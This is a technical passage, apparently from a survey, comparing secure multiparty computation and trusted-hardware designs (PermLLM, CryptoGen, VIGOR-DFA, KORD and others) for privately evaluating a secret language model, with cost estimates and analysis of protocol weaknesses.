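*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reverses this approach for text generation, using a fixed mask for the weights and new masks for the tokens. In the preparation phase, which the parties repeat only if the model changes, a semi-honest third party sends the model's owner a mask, and the owner sends the user the masked weights. In the offline phase, the third party supplies new vector masks and product shares for each token. The online phase then runs without the third party. A second protocol handles the cache as described above, masking only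 each new entry.

Zheng and colleagues tested PermLLM on ChatGLM-6B, which has just over six billion parameters, using questions of 6 to 62 tokens and generating 20 tokens for each. Each token after the first took about 3 seconds on a 1 Gbit/s connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, and about 7 seconds at 100 Mbit/s and 20 milliseconds. The time per token stayed the same as the text grew because the cache was kept, but 20 tokens are too few to show how attention behaves over a thousand.

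Each token used about 20 "Mb" of traffic. The unit must be megabytes, because an activation function on 100,000 numbers takes 1.15 "Mb", and a single copy of those numbers at 32 bits each is 3.2 megabits. The paper gives no size or time for the preparation and offline phases. At 4 bytes per parameter, the weight mask and the masked weights should each take about 25 GB.

PermLLM is so much lighter than SIGMA mainly because it has no FSS keys. For an activation function or softmax, the two parties shuffle the numbers in an order that only the model's owner and the third party know, and the user computes the function on the shuffled numbers in plaintext. Zheng and colleagues argue that the user can't guess the order, since 4,096 numbers have more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible arrangements. But the user still sees every value, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not a standard security assumption.

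The masks are also weaker. PermLLM uses real numbers, which graphics processors handle faster than whole numbers with wrap-around. A real-number mask can't make all values equally likely, so Zheng and colleagues make it about 100 times as large as the number it hides. The opened value still reveals a little about the secret. They note that the parties could switch to whole numbers, which would remove this weakness, but the protocol would still use shuffled values.

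When a rival tests a developer's secret model this way, the developer can't see the questions, but the rival collects thousands of shuffled intermediate values for every layer and token. Zheng and colleagues hide the true order of the final scores from the user, because enough scores in that order would reveal the model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent its vocabulary. A developer worried about a competitor would want much stronger evidence that the other values are harmless, especially over long answers. PermLLM shows that the mask reuse works for token-by-token generation, but its 3 seconds per token doesn't predict the speed of a system that also protects the activation functions with cryptography.

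### Stocking up for an unknown length

A model stops when it produces a special end token, and nobody can tell beforehand when it will. The parties therefore have to prepare enough randomness for the longest answer they allow. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and the answer ends after 1,000, they have used 2,900 GB of the 28,000 GB they prepared, and about 90% is left.

They can save part of the remainder. Nobody has opened anything with the unused masks, so the keys for rescaling and SiLU can serve the next question. These keys make up only about 4,300 GB of the remaining 25,000. Most of the rest is for attention, and it links each later position to all the earlier ones, including the 1,000 that the first answer used. At best, the next answer could begin at position 1,001 and ignore every link to those 1,000 positions. Four answers of 1,000 tokens would then use about 11,400 GB of the original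 stock, and the other 60% would be wasted.

A dealer that knows the typical length can do better by preparing separate sets, each for 1,000 tokens, and adding to a set when an answer runs long. Extending a set from 1,000 to 1,250 tokens takes another 1,140 GB, which takes 17 minutes to send over the fast link. The dealer has to stay available for this and keep its copies of A and all the masks on the cache. Keeping A prolongs the risk to the developer, because anyone who obtains A can add it to the opened D and get the weights. A dealer that delivers everything for the longest answer at once can delete A before the test begins.

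The parties must also avoid using saved material twice. Suppose a run crashes at token 600 and they start again from a backup of their keys. If the model picks its words at random, as most do, the second answer may differ from the first from token 50 on. The parties would then be hiding different numbers under masks they have already used, and each could subtract the old openings from the new ones to learn the difference between the hidden numbers. To prevent this, the parties must delete keys as they use them, and either continue a failed run exactly where it stopped or start again with new material.

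The amount of precomputed randomness used also reveals the length of the answer. The evaluator will read the answer anyway, but the developer isn't supposed to learn anything about the questions, and it can work out the length by counting the steps. A three-token answer suggests multiple choice, and a 2,000-token one suggests a proof or a program. Because the developer owns the model, it can also run questions it suspects are in the test and compare the lengths. With random sampling the match would only be approximate, but if the model always picks the most likely token, the lengths should agree almost exactly.

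The evaluator can hide the length by continuing with dummy tokens after the answer ends. Hiding it completely means running every answer to the limit, which takes 28,000 GB each. Rounding up to the next multiple of 500 tokens takes less data and reveals only a rough length, but an answer of 1,001 tokens would then need 5,300 GB instead of 2,900.

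## Interflow and CryptoGen: making material during the run or needing less of it

The parties don't have to guess the length of an answer if they make random material only while the model runs. The system in *Interflow*, from October 2026, supplies OTs this way. CryptoGen, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, does most of the arithmetic under homomorphic encryption, so it needs no matrix triples. Neither system uses a dealer, and both assume semi-honest parties.

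### A pool that keeps running dry

Cheetah, a 2022 system for private image classification, uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and OTs for ReLU and other steps that compare numbers. To compare two secret numbers, the parties split each into short digits. For every digit, the sender prepares an answer for each possible value of the receiver's digit, and the receiver uses an OT to get the answer for its own digit. The parties then combine these answers with logical ANDs, each of which uses up a bit triple made from two more OTs. According to *Interflow*, comparisons make up about 97% of ReLU and 56 to 67% of GELU and softmax.

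Cheetah generates its OTs with Ferret, keeps them in a pool of limited size, and stops to refill the pool whenever it runs out. *Interflow* measured these stops for one ResNet-50 image on a server and on a small development board.

| Machine | Pool | Refills | Comparison time lost | Total time lost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1,440 MB | 56 | 17.5% | 4.0% | 380 s |
| Small board | 119 MB | 2,269 | 43.0% | 21.7% | 455 s |

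The image uses 515 million OTs. Each refill supplies about 9 million on the server but only about 227,000 on the board, so the board stops to refill about 40 times as often.

### What the receiver can put off

In the earlier silent OT example, which used trees with four leaves, the receiver got three numbers per tree from the sender: the right node, a combination of the left leaves and a final correction. The receiver needs only these numbers to compute its leaves, so it can store them and expand the tree later. This saves little with four leaves, but Interflow's trees have 256, so the receiver stores 152 bytes per tree instead of 4,096.

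The sender can't postpone expanding the tree, because its messages combine nodes and leaves from the whole tree. It could discard the leaves afterwards and regenerate them when it needs them, but then it would expand the tree twice. In ResNet-50, the client is the receiver for 416 million of the 515 million OTs, so it can postpone most of its expansion.

Interflow moves this work to programmable logic, a part of the board's chip that designers can wire for one task. While the processor uses one batch of OTs, the logic prepares the next. Each batch has 5,888 positions, which is exactly 23 trees and a whole number of the groups in which the logic delivers OTs to the processor. If batches ended in the middle of a tree, the logic would have to expand some trees repeatedly, doing 2.34 times the necessary tree work. The OTs in memory never take up more than 28.6 MB.

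However, the smaller batches increase traffic. Interflow's settings require sending 9.22 bits per OT, compared with 0.44 for Cheetah's, or about 590 MB instead of 28 MB for one ResNet-50 image.

On a 1 Gbit/s link, Interflow ran ResNet-50 up to 1.26 times as fast as the software version and a single layer of BERT-base up to 1.21 times as fast. It also reduced the client's peak memory by up to 37%. The speed-up comes more from the overlap than from the hardware. A version that also generated OTs in programmable logic, but filled a whole pool before using it, was slower than the software version.

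The BERT result may overstate the benefit. For that test, the researchers replaced homomorphic multiplications in GELU and softmax with triples made from OTs, which increased the demand for OTs. They also didn't test text generation, where attention needs more OTs with every token.

### When generation sets the pace

Making material during the run removes the storage but not the work. Suppose each token uses m OTs, the parties can generate G OTs per second, and the rest of the computation takes t seconds per token. If the two kinds of work overlap perfectly, each token takes

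max(t, m/G) seconds

in the long run. A stock of S OTs prepared beforehand doesn't change this rate. It saves at most S/G seconds over the entire answer, which is the time the parties would have needed to generate the stock.

*Ironman* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) timed Ferret on a 24-core server processor. The results imply that Ferret makes 33.6 million OTs in 0.64 seconds, or about 52 million per second. Suppose a token needs 515 million OTs, as many as the ResNet-50 image, and everything else takes 5 seconds.

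1. Generating the OTs takes 9.8 seconds per token, so generation sets the pace. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 hours and 44 minutes.
2. A stock of 10 billion OTs would occupy 160 GB per party and shorten the run by just over three minutes.
3. On the graphics processor that Lin and colleagues tested, generation is 5.88 times as fast and takes 1.7 seconds per token. The other 5 seconds now set the pace, the answer takes 83 minutes, and the stock saves nothing.

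In hybrid systems, which combine homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, Lin and colleagues found that generating OTs took 51 to 69% of the total time once a graphics processor handled the linear layers. They designed a chip that sits beside the computer's memory and, in simulation, makes OTs up to 237 times as fast as the server processor does. With this chip, the time for BERT-base fell from 528 to 190 seconds on a fast connection. On a slower connection with a 20-millisecond delay, the time fell only from 667 to 437 seconds, because the traffic between the parties had become the bottleneck.

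The same limit applies to a dealer that sends FSS keys during the run. By the formula in the previous section, SIGMA needs 1.44 binary gigabytes (1.55 billion bytes) of new keys for the first token and 4.22 (4.53 billion bytes) for the thousandth, in addition to the mask for the weights. These keys take 1.3 and 3.9 seconds to arrive at 9.4 Gbit/s, and 41 and 119 seconds at 305 Mbit/s. The parties would no longer need to store 2,900 GB, but the dealer would have to stay connected throughout the test.

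MP-SPDZ can already work this way, because its online phase can read material through named pipes, which pass data between running programs without saving it to disk. One program could therefore make triples while another uses them. Whether the program making triples can keep up depends on its generation rate, which many papers leave out. In *CRYPTDough*, Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026) describe a system for analyzing secret data that can make triples on the fly or read stored ones. They call making them on the fly expensive, but report only online times for the protocols that would suit two rivals.

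### Encrypted text and plaintext weights

CryptoGen avoids most of this demand. The evaluator encrypts its prompt under its own key, and the developer computes on the ciphertexts using its plaintext weights. The developer can't read the text, and the weights never leave its machine. Multiplying an encrypted number by a known one doesn't require a triple or a message, so the parties don't need matrix triples or a mask for the weights.

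Homomorphic operations are slow, but each one acts on many numbers at once. A CryptoGen ciphertext has 8,192 positions, each holding a number. To combine numbers in different positions, the developer has to rotate the ciphertext, which takes extra time. Speed therefore depends on how the parties arrange the numbers, and CryptoGen uses different arrangements for prefill and decoding.

During prefill, it groups the numbers by feature. GPT-2, which Zhang and colleagues tested, represents each token by 768 numbers, or features. With a 128-token prompt, one ciphertext holds 64 features for all 128 tokens, so the prompt fills 12 ciphertexts.

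Each decoding step has only one new token. In the first arrangement, that token would fill one position in every 128, and the developer would do as much work as for the whole prompt. CryptoGen instead puts the token's 768 numbers side by side in a single ciphertext. Zhang and colleagues compare CryptoGen with BOLT, a 2024 hybrid system built for classification. For one of the products with the weights, generating five tokens after a 128-token prompt takes 320 multiplications and 25 rotations in CryptoGen, compared with 3,840 multiplications and 215 rotations in BOLT.

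### An encrypted cache in two parts

In the KV cache, the prompt's keys and values stay grouped by feature, while those of the generated tokens are grouped by token. At each step, the developer has to multiply the new token's encrypted query by the encrypted keys in both parts.

To compute the scores for the whole prompt, the developer copies one number from the query into every position where it is needed and multiplies the copies by the matching feature of all the prompt's tokens. It repeats this for each feature and adds up the results.

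For the generated tokens, it multiplies the query by the stored keys position by position and adds up the products for each token by folding. To add up 3, 1, 4 and 2, for example, it rotates them by two places to get 4, 2, 3 and 1, and adds the two lists to get 7, 3, 7 and 3. Rotating that result by one place and adding again gives 10 in every position. A vector of 64 numbers takes six rotate-and-add steps.

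Each attention head in GPT-2 uses keys of 64 numbers, so a ciphertext has room for 128 keys. To add a new key, the developer multiplies the key's ciphertext by a list that is 1 in the next 64 free positions and 0 elsewhere, then adds the result to the cache. Each head fills one ciphertext with keys and another with values every 128 tokens. With Zhang and colleagues' parameters, the encrypted cache should take up about 1 MB per token, or 1 GB for 1,000 tokens.

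The parties also have to refresh the cache's ciphertexts before their noise gets too large for decryption.

1. The developer picks random numbers r and subtracts them from the encrypted cache.
2. The evaluator decrypts the result, which the random numbers mask, and encrypts it again with little noise.
3. The developer adds r back.

The mask protects the weights, which an evaluator could work out if it saw the cached vectors for enough known prompts. Each refresh needs new random numbers, but the developer can generate them alone because they don't have to match anything the evaluator holds. CryptoGen refreshes the cache only when the noise is close to the limit, and in tests with up to 512 tokens, refreshing added less than 1% to the running time.

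### Minutes per token for a small model

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 base, which has 12 blocks and about 124 million parameters, on a 16-core workstation. They report that CryptoGen's latency per token is 4.4 to 7.6 times lower than BOLT's for inputs of 128 to 512 tokens. BOLT cannot reuse a cache, so they had to make it reprocess the whole text for every token. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of the cache more than the difference between the two systems' encryption.

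They also timed a single block.

| Tokens | BOLT | CryptoGen | CryptoGen's attention products | CryptoGen's nonlinear steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.9 s | 9.6 s | 0.6 s | 2.1 s |
| 128 | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 7.3 s | 2.2 s |
| 256 | 81.1 s | 33.8 s | 24.6 s | 2.1 s |
| 512 | 225.7 s | 65.6 s | 56.7 s | 2.3 s |

By these figures, CryptoGen is only 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast as BOLT at 128 to 512 tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the end-to-end speed-up is larger.

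Multiplying the time for one block by 12 gives about two minutes for a token at the start and 13 minutes at 512 tokens. Extending a 64-token prompt to 512 tokens would take more than two days, even though the model has less than a fiftieth of Llama2-7B's parameters. At 512 tokens, the attention products take 86% of the time. CryptoGen doesn't need a stockpile of matrix triples, but the parties have to wait for encrypted multiplication instead.

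BOLT's memory use jumps each time the text fills another block of ciphertexts. CryptoGen's peak memory use is lower and grows much more smoothly. The tests ran on a machine with 125 GiB of memory. GPT-2's answers under CryptoGen should be about as good as usual. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of articles, CryptoGen's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 30.66, compared with 30.63 without encryption. The largest gap was on another collection, the Penn Treebank, where perplexity was 54.64 with CryptoGen and 53.65 without encryption.

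### What still needs oblivious transfer

CryptoGen's encryption supports addition and multiplication but not comparisons, so the parties switch to secret shares for GELU, softmax and normalization. The developer subtracts a random mask from the ciphertext and keeps the mask as its share. The evaluator decrypts the result and keeps that as its share. After the nonlinear step, the evaluator encrypts its share of the output, and the developer adds its own share to that ciphertext.

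The conversion needs no correlated randomness, but the nonlinear step does. For GELU, the parties must check whether the input lies between −3.2 and 3.2. They use a polynomial inside that range, and outside it GELU is almost the same as ReLU. CryptoGen takes its protocols for these steps from BOLT and from EzPC, a library for two-party computation. Lin and colleagues explain that both use OTs, so the parties still have to stock OTs or generate them during the run.

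They need far fewer OTs than a system that also uses them for the matrix products. The cache also helps, because only the new token passes through GELU. The nonlinear steps take about 28 seconds per token across all 12 blocks at 512 tokens. If faster hardware sped up the encrypted products, these steps would become the next bottleneck.

### Seven billion parameters and more

*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already used a hybrid design for a larger model. It reduced the traffic for matrix products by 80 to 90% and ran LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors at about 8 minutes per token. It also does the multiplications in GELU and softmax homomorphically, so it uses OTs mainly for comparisons. Lu (2025) explains in the conference slides that the design minimizes total communication and doesn't separate an offline phase, so the 8 minutes should include generating the OTs. At that rate,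 1,000 tokens would take five and a half days, even if later tokens took no longer than the first.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the OTs as well. The developer computes the whole model, including the nonlinear functions, under homomorphic encryption. It reduces the noise by bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes a ciphertext without decrypting it or involving the evaluator. Cachemir keeps an encrypted KV cache. Its ciphertexts have room for several copies of a token's vector, and the developer uses the copies to compute different parts of a matrix product in parallel.

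On a graphics processor, Cachemir takes less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. If the time per token stayed the same for longer texts, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take up to 28 hours. The parties would need no correlated randomness. Zhang and colleagues chose the hybrid approach because computing GELU and softmax under encryption requires polynomial approximations, which can make the answers less accurate, and because bootstrapping is slow.

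None of these systems lets the evaluator check the developer's work. In Cachemir, the developer does nearly all the computing alone. The developer could switch to different weights halfway through the test, and the evaluator would still receive a ciphertext that decrypts normally.

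## Trusted DFA and VIGOR-DFA: a protected chip in each party's machine

A dealer can make FSS keys in seconds, but the parties have to trust it and wait for hundreds of gigabytes of keys to arrive. Several designs replace the dealer with protected hardware in the parties' own machines. If neither party can look inside it, the hardware can handle both sides' masks and make each key when the run needs it.

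### Otak: dealers from three vendors

In 2020, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues described an early version of this idea, called Otak, in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*. Otak splits a neural network's computation between two cloud providers and uses TEEs only in the offline phase, to generate FSS keys. Ordinary machines make the Beaver triples and run the online phase. The trusted code has fewer than 1,300 lines, about 15 to 29 times fewer than in earlier TEE-based systems.

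Nawaz and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on a single kind of TEE. Software bugs can leak data, and an attacker with physical access can measure the power draw or tap the wires to memory. The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, may also have built in a backdoor. Each Otak server therefore uses TEEs from three vendors, and the TEEs generate the keys with a three-party protocol. The keys stay secret even if an attacker controls one vendor's TEEs at both servers.

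Otak's computing and traffic cost 5.4 to 385 times less than those of earlier two-server systems that used only cryptography. But it assumes semi-honest servers, which still have to prepare a full set of keys before each run.

### Keys that never leave the module

Huang, Maeng and Suh, who also wrote *Beyond Latency*, published a design in August 2026 that stores no keys. Their distributed function accelerator (DFA) is a small module on the GPU chip, next to the L2 cache. Xue and colleagues describe its trusted mode, in which each party has one module that takes over the dealer's work.

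1. The modules attest to each other, meaning that each proves which code and settings it runs. They then agree on a secret key K that neither host machine sees.
2. For each gate, both modules combine K with a counter to derive the same mask r and the same two root seeds, without exchanging messages. Each party gets its share of r, and the parties open c = x + r as usual.
3. Each module follows both seeds down the tree and computes the correction words, just as a dealer would.
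4. It applies each correction word to its own party's evaluation straight away and then erases it. Only that party's share of the result leaves the module.

Both modules do the dealer's part, which raises the total work on the tree by half, but no key has to be sent over the network or stored on disk.

For BERT-Base with 128 tokens, offline traffic falls from 17.1 to 0.1 GB and latency from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds. Nearly all of this gain comes from not sending the keys. The comparison assumes a 1 GB/s link, on which sending 17.1 GB takes 17.1 seconds, so the rest of the original run takes about 1.7 seconds.

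### What a dishonest host could do

Trusted DFA is secure only if both parties run the prescribed software. The module is a tiny part of each machine. The host, which includes the operating system, the drivers and the rest of the GPU, handles everything else. A developer that controls its own host could try several attacks:

- It could add an error to a share. The error changes the result of a comparison only if the secret number is close to the threshold, so a changed answer tells the developer something about the evaluator's question.
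- It could reset the counter, so that the module uses the same mask for two secrets.
- It could ask its module for the evaluator's half of a key as well as its own, and work out the mask from the two halves.
- It could change a number in memory just after the module has checked it.

Attestation does not prevent these attacks because it covers only the code inside the module. Xue and colleagues designed VIGOR-DFA, published in October 2026, to prevent them.

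### Tags, frozen data and a ledger

VIGOR-DFA puts SPDZ-style tags on every shared value. The modules know the tag keys, while each host holds only a share of them. To tag the result of an FSS key, each module changes its share by a fresh random number that cancels out in the sum. It then multiplies the new share by the tag key and hides the product with a second random number. The example below uses arithmetic modulo 101, a tag key of 37, and the random numbers 20 and 50.

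| Step | Developer | Evaluator | Sum mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the FSS key | 60 | 46 | 5 |
| Add or subtract 20 | 80 | 26 | 5 |
| Multiply by 37, then add or subtract 50 | 81 | 3 | 84 |

The correct tag is 37·5 = 185, which is 84 mod 101. Without the 50, the developer would receive 31 as its tag share for 80 and could recover the key, 37, by dividing 31 by 80 modulo 101.

The obvious alternative, building an extra tree for every tag, makes each gate almost four times slower. But it would add only 8% to BERT-Base's total running time, because FSS gates are a small part of the run.

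A module tags only results that it has computed or verified itself. If it tagged unverified numbers from the host, a dishonest host could get a valid tag for any false value.

Before checking opened values, each module copies the data into protected memory, and the two modules exchange hashes of their copies. They draw the random weights for the check only after this exchange, so a host cannot choose errors to fit the weights. If a host knew in advance that the weights for two values were 3 and 5, it could add 5 to the first value and subtract 3 from the second, and the errors would cancel because 3·5 − 5·3 = 0. Changing the original memory afterwards has no effect, because the module uses only its own copy.

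Each module also keeps a record of the randomness it has used. Every random number is labeled with its session, gate and purpose, and the module marks the label as used before it outputs anything. Each module has a fixed role, so it cannot produce the other party's half. It releases no result until the check has succeeded, and after any failure it does not continue with the same material.

VIGOR-DFA uses numbers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 with three independent tags, so each share takes 32 bytes instead of 8. With one tag, the chance of accepting a wrong value at least once in 2³² checks could be as high as one in 270 million. With three, it is at most about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

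### Modelled and executed results

The table shows one pass over 128 tokens, with a 1 GB/s local link and a 70 MB/s long-distance link that has a 70-millisecond round trip.

| Model and system | Offline traffic | Local network | Long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, semi-honest dealer | 17.1 GB | 18.8 s | 296 s |
| BERT-Base, trusted DFA | 0.1 GB | 1.42 s | 46.4 s |
| BERT-Base, Shark-type dealer | 37.6 GB | 43.9 s | 630 s |
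| BERT-Base, VIGOR-DFA | under 1 MB | 3.83 s | 89.7 s |
| Llama2-7B, trusted DFA | 0.81 GB | 18.0 s | 193 s |
| Llama2-7B, VIGOR-DFA | under 1 MB | 63.1 s | 387 s |

VIGOR-DFA cuts the offline traffic for BERT-Base from 37.6 GB in the Shark-type protocol to under 1 MB. It takes 2.7 times as long as semi-honest trusted DFA, mainly because the GPU has to repeat the matrix products for the tags. These products take 2.60 of the 3.83 seconds, while all the nonlinear gates take 0.13 seconds.

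The figures rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Trusted DFA's latencies | measured A100 GPU runs combined with a simulated module |
| 37.6 GB for a Shark-type dealer | the semi-honest 17.1 GB multiplied by an assumed factor of 2.2 |
| VIGOR-DFA's latencies and traffic | a performance model fitted to trusted DFA's published latencies |
| Error bound of 2⁻¹⁴⁸ | a proof that assumes the modules work correctly |
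| Correctness of the algorithms | 22 unit tests of a Python program, all passed |

The performance model has five parameters but only two published latencies per neural network to fit them to, so a close fit doesn't validate the model, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. The Python tests include 21,840 small cases of making and evaluating keys, and the program rejected reused masks and altered tags. The tests show that the algorithms give correct answers, but they don't measure how fast a chip would run them. Xue and colleagues write that they have completed tests of the GPU code and the circuit design, but they still list exact versions of both among the things a deployment would need.

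The modelled speed-up over the Shark-type dealer also depends on when the keys arrive. It is 11.4-fold if the parties have to wait for the keys and 1.6-fold if they already have them. Two rivals that can ship disks weeks in advance would therefore gain less speed by switching, although they would no longer need the disks.

### A thousand tokens

The modules would make each key when the model reaches the gate, so the parties wouldn't have to predict an answer's length or prepare keys for the longest possible one. By the earlier estimate, SIGMA needs 2,900 GB of keys for 1,000 tokens of Llama2-7B. Xue and colleagues put trusted DFA's speed at 113 million gates per second for 61-bit inputs, where each key would take 1,016 bytes. At that rate, a module could do the equivalent work in about half a minute, although keys that it has to evaluate at many points would take longer.

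VIGOR-DFA would need to change how it masks the model's weights to handle long answers. Its multiplication protocol draws new masks for both matrices every time. If it masked Llama2-7B's weights again for each token, each party would have to send 52 GB each time, which takes 52 seconds at 1 GB/s. The modelled 63 seconds for a 128-token pass can't include this step, because the matrix products alone take 52 seconds, leaving only 11. The modules could keep one mask for the weights, as PermLLM does, but the ledger would need a rule for this exception and the security proof would have to cover it. Each party would also need 208 GB to store its authenticated shares of that mask.

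Distance is also a problem, because each check takes two round trips and the model can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. Over the long-distance link, the extra checking adds 39 seconds to a single pass of BERT-Base. For a model of the same depth generating 1,000 tokens, the extra checks alone would take almost 11 hours. With both machines in the same building, they would take less than a minute.

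### A chip in the rival's building

The DFA module has to be part of the GPU, so a GPU manufacturer would have to build it. Xue and colleagues estimate that a complete VIGOR-DFA module takes up only 0.046% of an A100 chip. But both rivals would have to trust the manufacturer, and if they bought from the same one, a backdoor would affect both modules. Each VIGOR-DFA module holds K and all the tag keys, whereas Otak divides the secrets among vendors.

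The more serious weakness is that each party keeps one of these modules in its own building. A developer that extracted K from its module could compute every mask and subtract it from the opened values to read the evaluator's questions. An evaluator that did the same could recover the weights. One successful attack on either module is enough, because the module's owner already has the messages that a party sees during the run. With an ordinary dealer, an attacker would need to obtain both those messages and the dealer's masks.

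Xue and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their proof. An owner could open the chip and probe its wires, measure its power use, or disturb it with light. A well-timed disturbance could make the module accept a failed check, in which case the 2⁻¹⁴⁸ bound would no longer apply, or produce a wrong triple with valid tags. The host also controls the GPU's voltage through its driver, and attackers have caused errors in Intel's TEEs by manipulating voltage this way. The proof assumes that the host cannot change the module's voltage or clock.

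Erasing K after the test would prevent anyone from recovering the masks by opening the chip later, but an attack during the test would still work. The rivals could put both machines in a guarded building that neither controls, but then they would have to trust whoever runs it.

Rollback is a separate danger that doesn't require opening the chip. If the developer could restore the module to an earlier state, the module would hand out the same masks again. To prevent this, Xue and colleagues require either a trusted counter that never goes backwards or a complete restart with a new K after every reboot, but they haven't implemented either. With the restart option, a crash at token 600 would force the parties to attest again and put new masks on the weights and the cache. Either party can also cause this delay deliberately, because VIGOR-DFA can detect interference but can't make a party finish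 the run.

### Why not put the whole model in a TEE?

In the standard version of VIGOR-DFA, the module can recover each input x because it holds the mask r and can compute x = c − r once the parties open c = x + r. Xue and colleagues concede that FSS therefore adds no formal confidentiality. The module could instead compute the activation function on x and return fresh shares of the result. In their performance model, doing this for every gate takes 3.82 seconds for BERT-Base, compared with 3.83 seconds for the default mixture of methods.

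A TEE that protects the whole GPU would avoid the shares, tags and network rounds. Nawaz and colleagues cite one TEE system, PRIVADO, that adds less than 20% overhead to ordinary inference. Trask and colleagues' test of Gemini had already shown that two organizations can run a private evaluation in a TEE.

The best argument for the small module is that the rivals have to trust less hardware and software. With a GPU-wide TEE, they must trust the whole GPU and its firmware, and a flaw in either could expose the weights and the questions. In VIGOR-DFA, the GPU handles only one party's shares, so someone who broke into it or tapped its memory would see random-looking numbers. The module is also much simpler than a general-purpose processor and lacks the shared caches that many attacks on TEEs exploit. Still, Xue and colleagues point out that even small security chips have gone on sale with serious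 flaws.

This argument is not a reason to have two parties, because a single server could use one small module to check its own untrusted GPU. To test whether C = AB, for example, the module can pick a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv), which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. Splitting the tags between two hosts makes it possible to check all the GPU's linear algebra whenever the parties open a value, without a separate test for each product. The split gives no extra protection if someone breaks a module.

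In the two-party design, rivals who decide not to trust the hardware can still run the same compiled model with an established protocol that is secure against malicious parties, using the accelerator only to expand their own keys. They would then need a dealer or a resource-intensive joint offline phase again, and would lose most of the savings.

VIGOR-DFA can also prevent a developer from substituting another model during an evaluation. The client or an independent authority approves a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights beforehand. The module computes the fingerprint of the exact data it loads and stops if it doesn't match the approved one. A TEE could run the same check.

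For two rivals, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether they trust a small module in the other's building more than a complete GPU. If they trust a GPU-wide TEE, VIGOR-DFA takes longer and adds little benefit.

### KORD and VeriFSS: keys without a dealer

Two parties can also make FSS keys without a dealer, but they have to expand the whole tree and exchange messages at every level to compute the correction word. In *KORD*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the best earlier protocol at about 80 KB of traffic per party and 298 messages for one 16-bit key. SIGMA's version of such a key is 177 bytes. At this ratio, making 2,900 GB of keys would take about 1,300 TB of traffic. The protocol's own formula gives 77 TB.

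KORD uses a pair of protected chips to reduce this to one exchange per key.

1. The chips attest to each other once and agree on secret keys.
2. The parties hold shares of the secret position and of the value that the function returns there. Each gives its shares to its own chip, which encrypts them.
3. The parties exchange the encrypted shares, which take 8 bytes in each direction for a 32-bit key.
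4. Each chip decrypts and combines the shares. It derives the same two root seeds as the other chip, computes the correction words, and outputs only its own party's half of the key.

Existing FSS software can use the keys without changes. Unlike a DFA module, a KORD chip doesn't need to see the values the parties open during the run. A party that broke into its own chip would still learn everything, because it could combine the masks from the chip with the opened values on its computer. Peng and colleagues warn that breaking either chip exposes both parties' keys and masks, and that a party that can't inspect or attest the other's chip has no remedy.

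They implemented KORD on a programmable chip. On the board, it produced 60 correct keys and rejected altered and replayed messages, and a version that handles both point and comparison functions made 4.83 million 32-bit keys per second. They project 12.75 million per second for a version that makes only point-function keys. For ResNet-18, an image classifier that uses 6.7 million keys, they estimate 1.5 seconds to make the keys, versus 54 seconds for a dealer to make and deliver them.

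At the projected rate, KORD would take a little over seven minutes to make as many gigabytes of keys as SIGMA needs for 1,000 tokens, with only tens of gigabytes of traffic between the parties. The chip would have to output 6.9 GB per second, and Peng and colleagues haven't built an interface that fast. The parties would also have to store the keys or use them immediately.

KORD assumes semi-honest parties and has the same rollback problem as VIGOR-DFA. If a chip's counter went back to an old value, the chip would encrypt new shares with random numbers it had already used, revealing how the old and new shares differ. Peng and colleagues therefore require each chip to save its new counter before it releases a key, but their prototype doesn't keep the counter safe after the power goes off.

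VeriFSS, another 2026 design, protects against malicious parties without trusted hardware or a dealer. Xue and colleagues explain that the two parties generate the keys interactively and use authenticated shares. VeriFSS then checks that the messages from key generation, the function in the key and the shares from its evaluation all belong to the same run. A party therefore can't prepare a key honestly and then swap in a different function or change the result. This avoids the risk that either party breaks into a chip, but the parties must again exchange messages to make every key.

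## Outside dealers: who could supply material to two rivals

SIGMA's dealer would take about four minutes to generate the keys for a thousand-token answer, far less time than two rivals would need to generate them together. If the rivals don't want to rely on a chip in each other's buildings, they can ask an outside organization to be the dealer.

### Reading secrets and spoiling results

In the first Beaver example, the dealer picked the mask a = 20 and the parties opened x − a = 51. Anyone who knows both numbers can add them to get 71, which is 7 mod 64, the secret weight. *Perfectly Secure Synchronous MPC with Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees Against General Adversaries* (2022) points out that the mask protects x only from someone to whom a is random. The dealer picked a, so the mask does not protect x from the dealer.

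The dealer can also send a wrong triple, with c = ab + δ. Any product computed with this triple is off by δ. With δ = 3, the parties would get 38 for 7 times 5. The dealer can do this without seeing any messages, but the parties can catch it by sacrificing a second triple, as in SPDZ. No such test can show whether the dealer kept a copy of a, b and c, since copying doesn't change the numbers.

Neither rival can be the dealer. If the evaluator were the dealer, it would know the weight mask A and could add it to W − A, which it receives at the start of the run, to get the weights. If the developer were the dealer, it would know the masks on the evaluator's tokens and could read the questions. Each side could safely choose the mask for its own input, but somebody still has to multiply the two masks, and the values in later layers need masks that neither side knows.

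*Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* lets the client supply the triples. The client owns all the data and wants to hide it from the two servers that do the computing, so it learns nothing new from knowing the masks. Two rivals each have a secret to protect from the other, so they need a third party to supply the triples.

### A dealer that leaves before the test

In *Commodity-Based Cryptography*, Beaver (1997) proposed that parties get their random material from servers, much as they would buy any other commodity. The servers never receive the parties' inputs. They don't communicate with one another and need no information about whether other servers exist.

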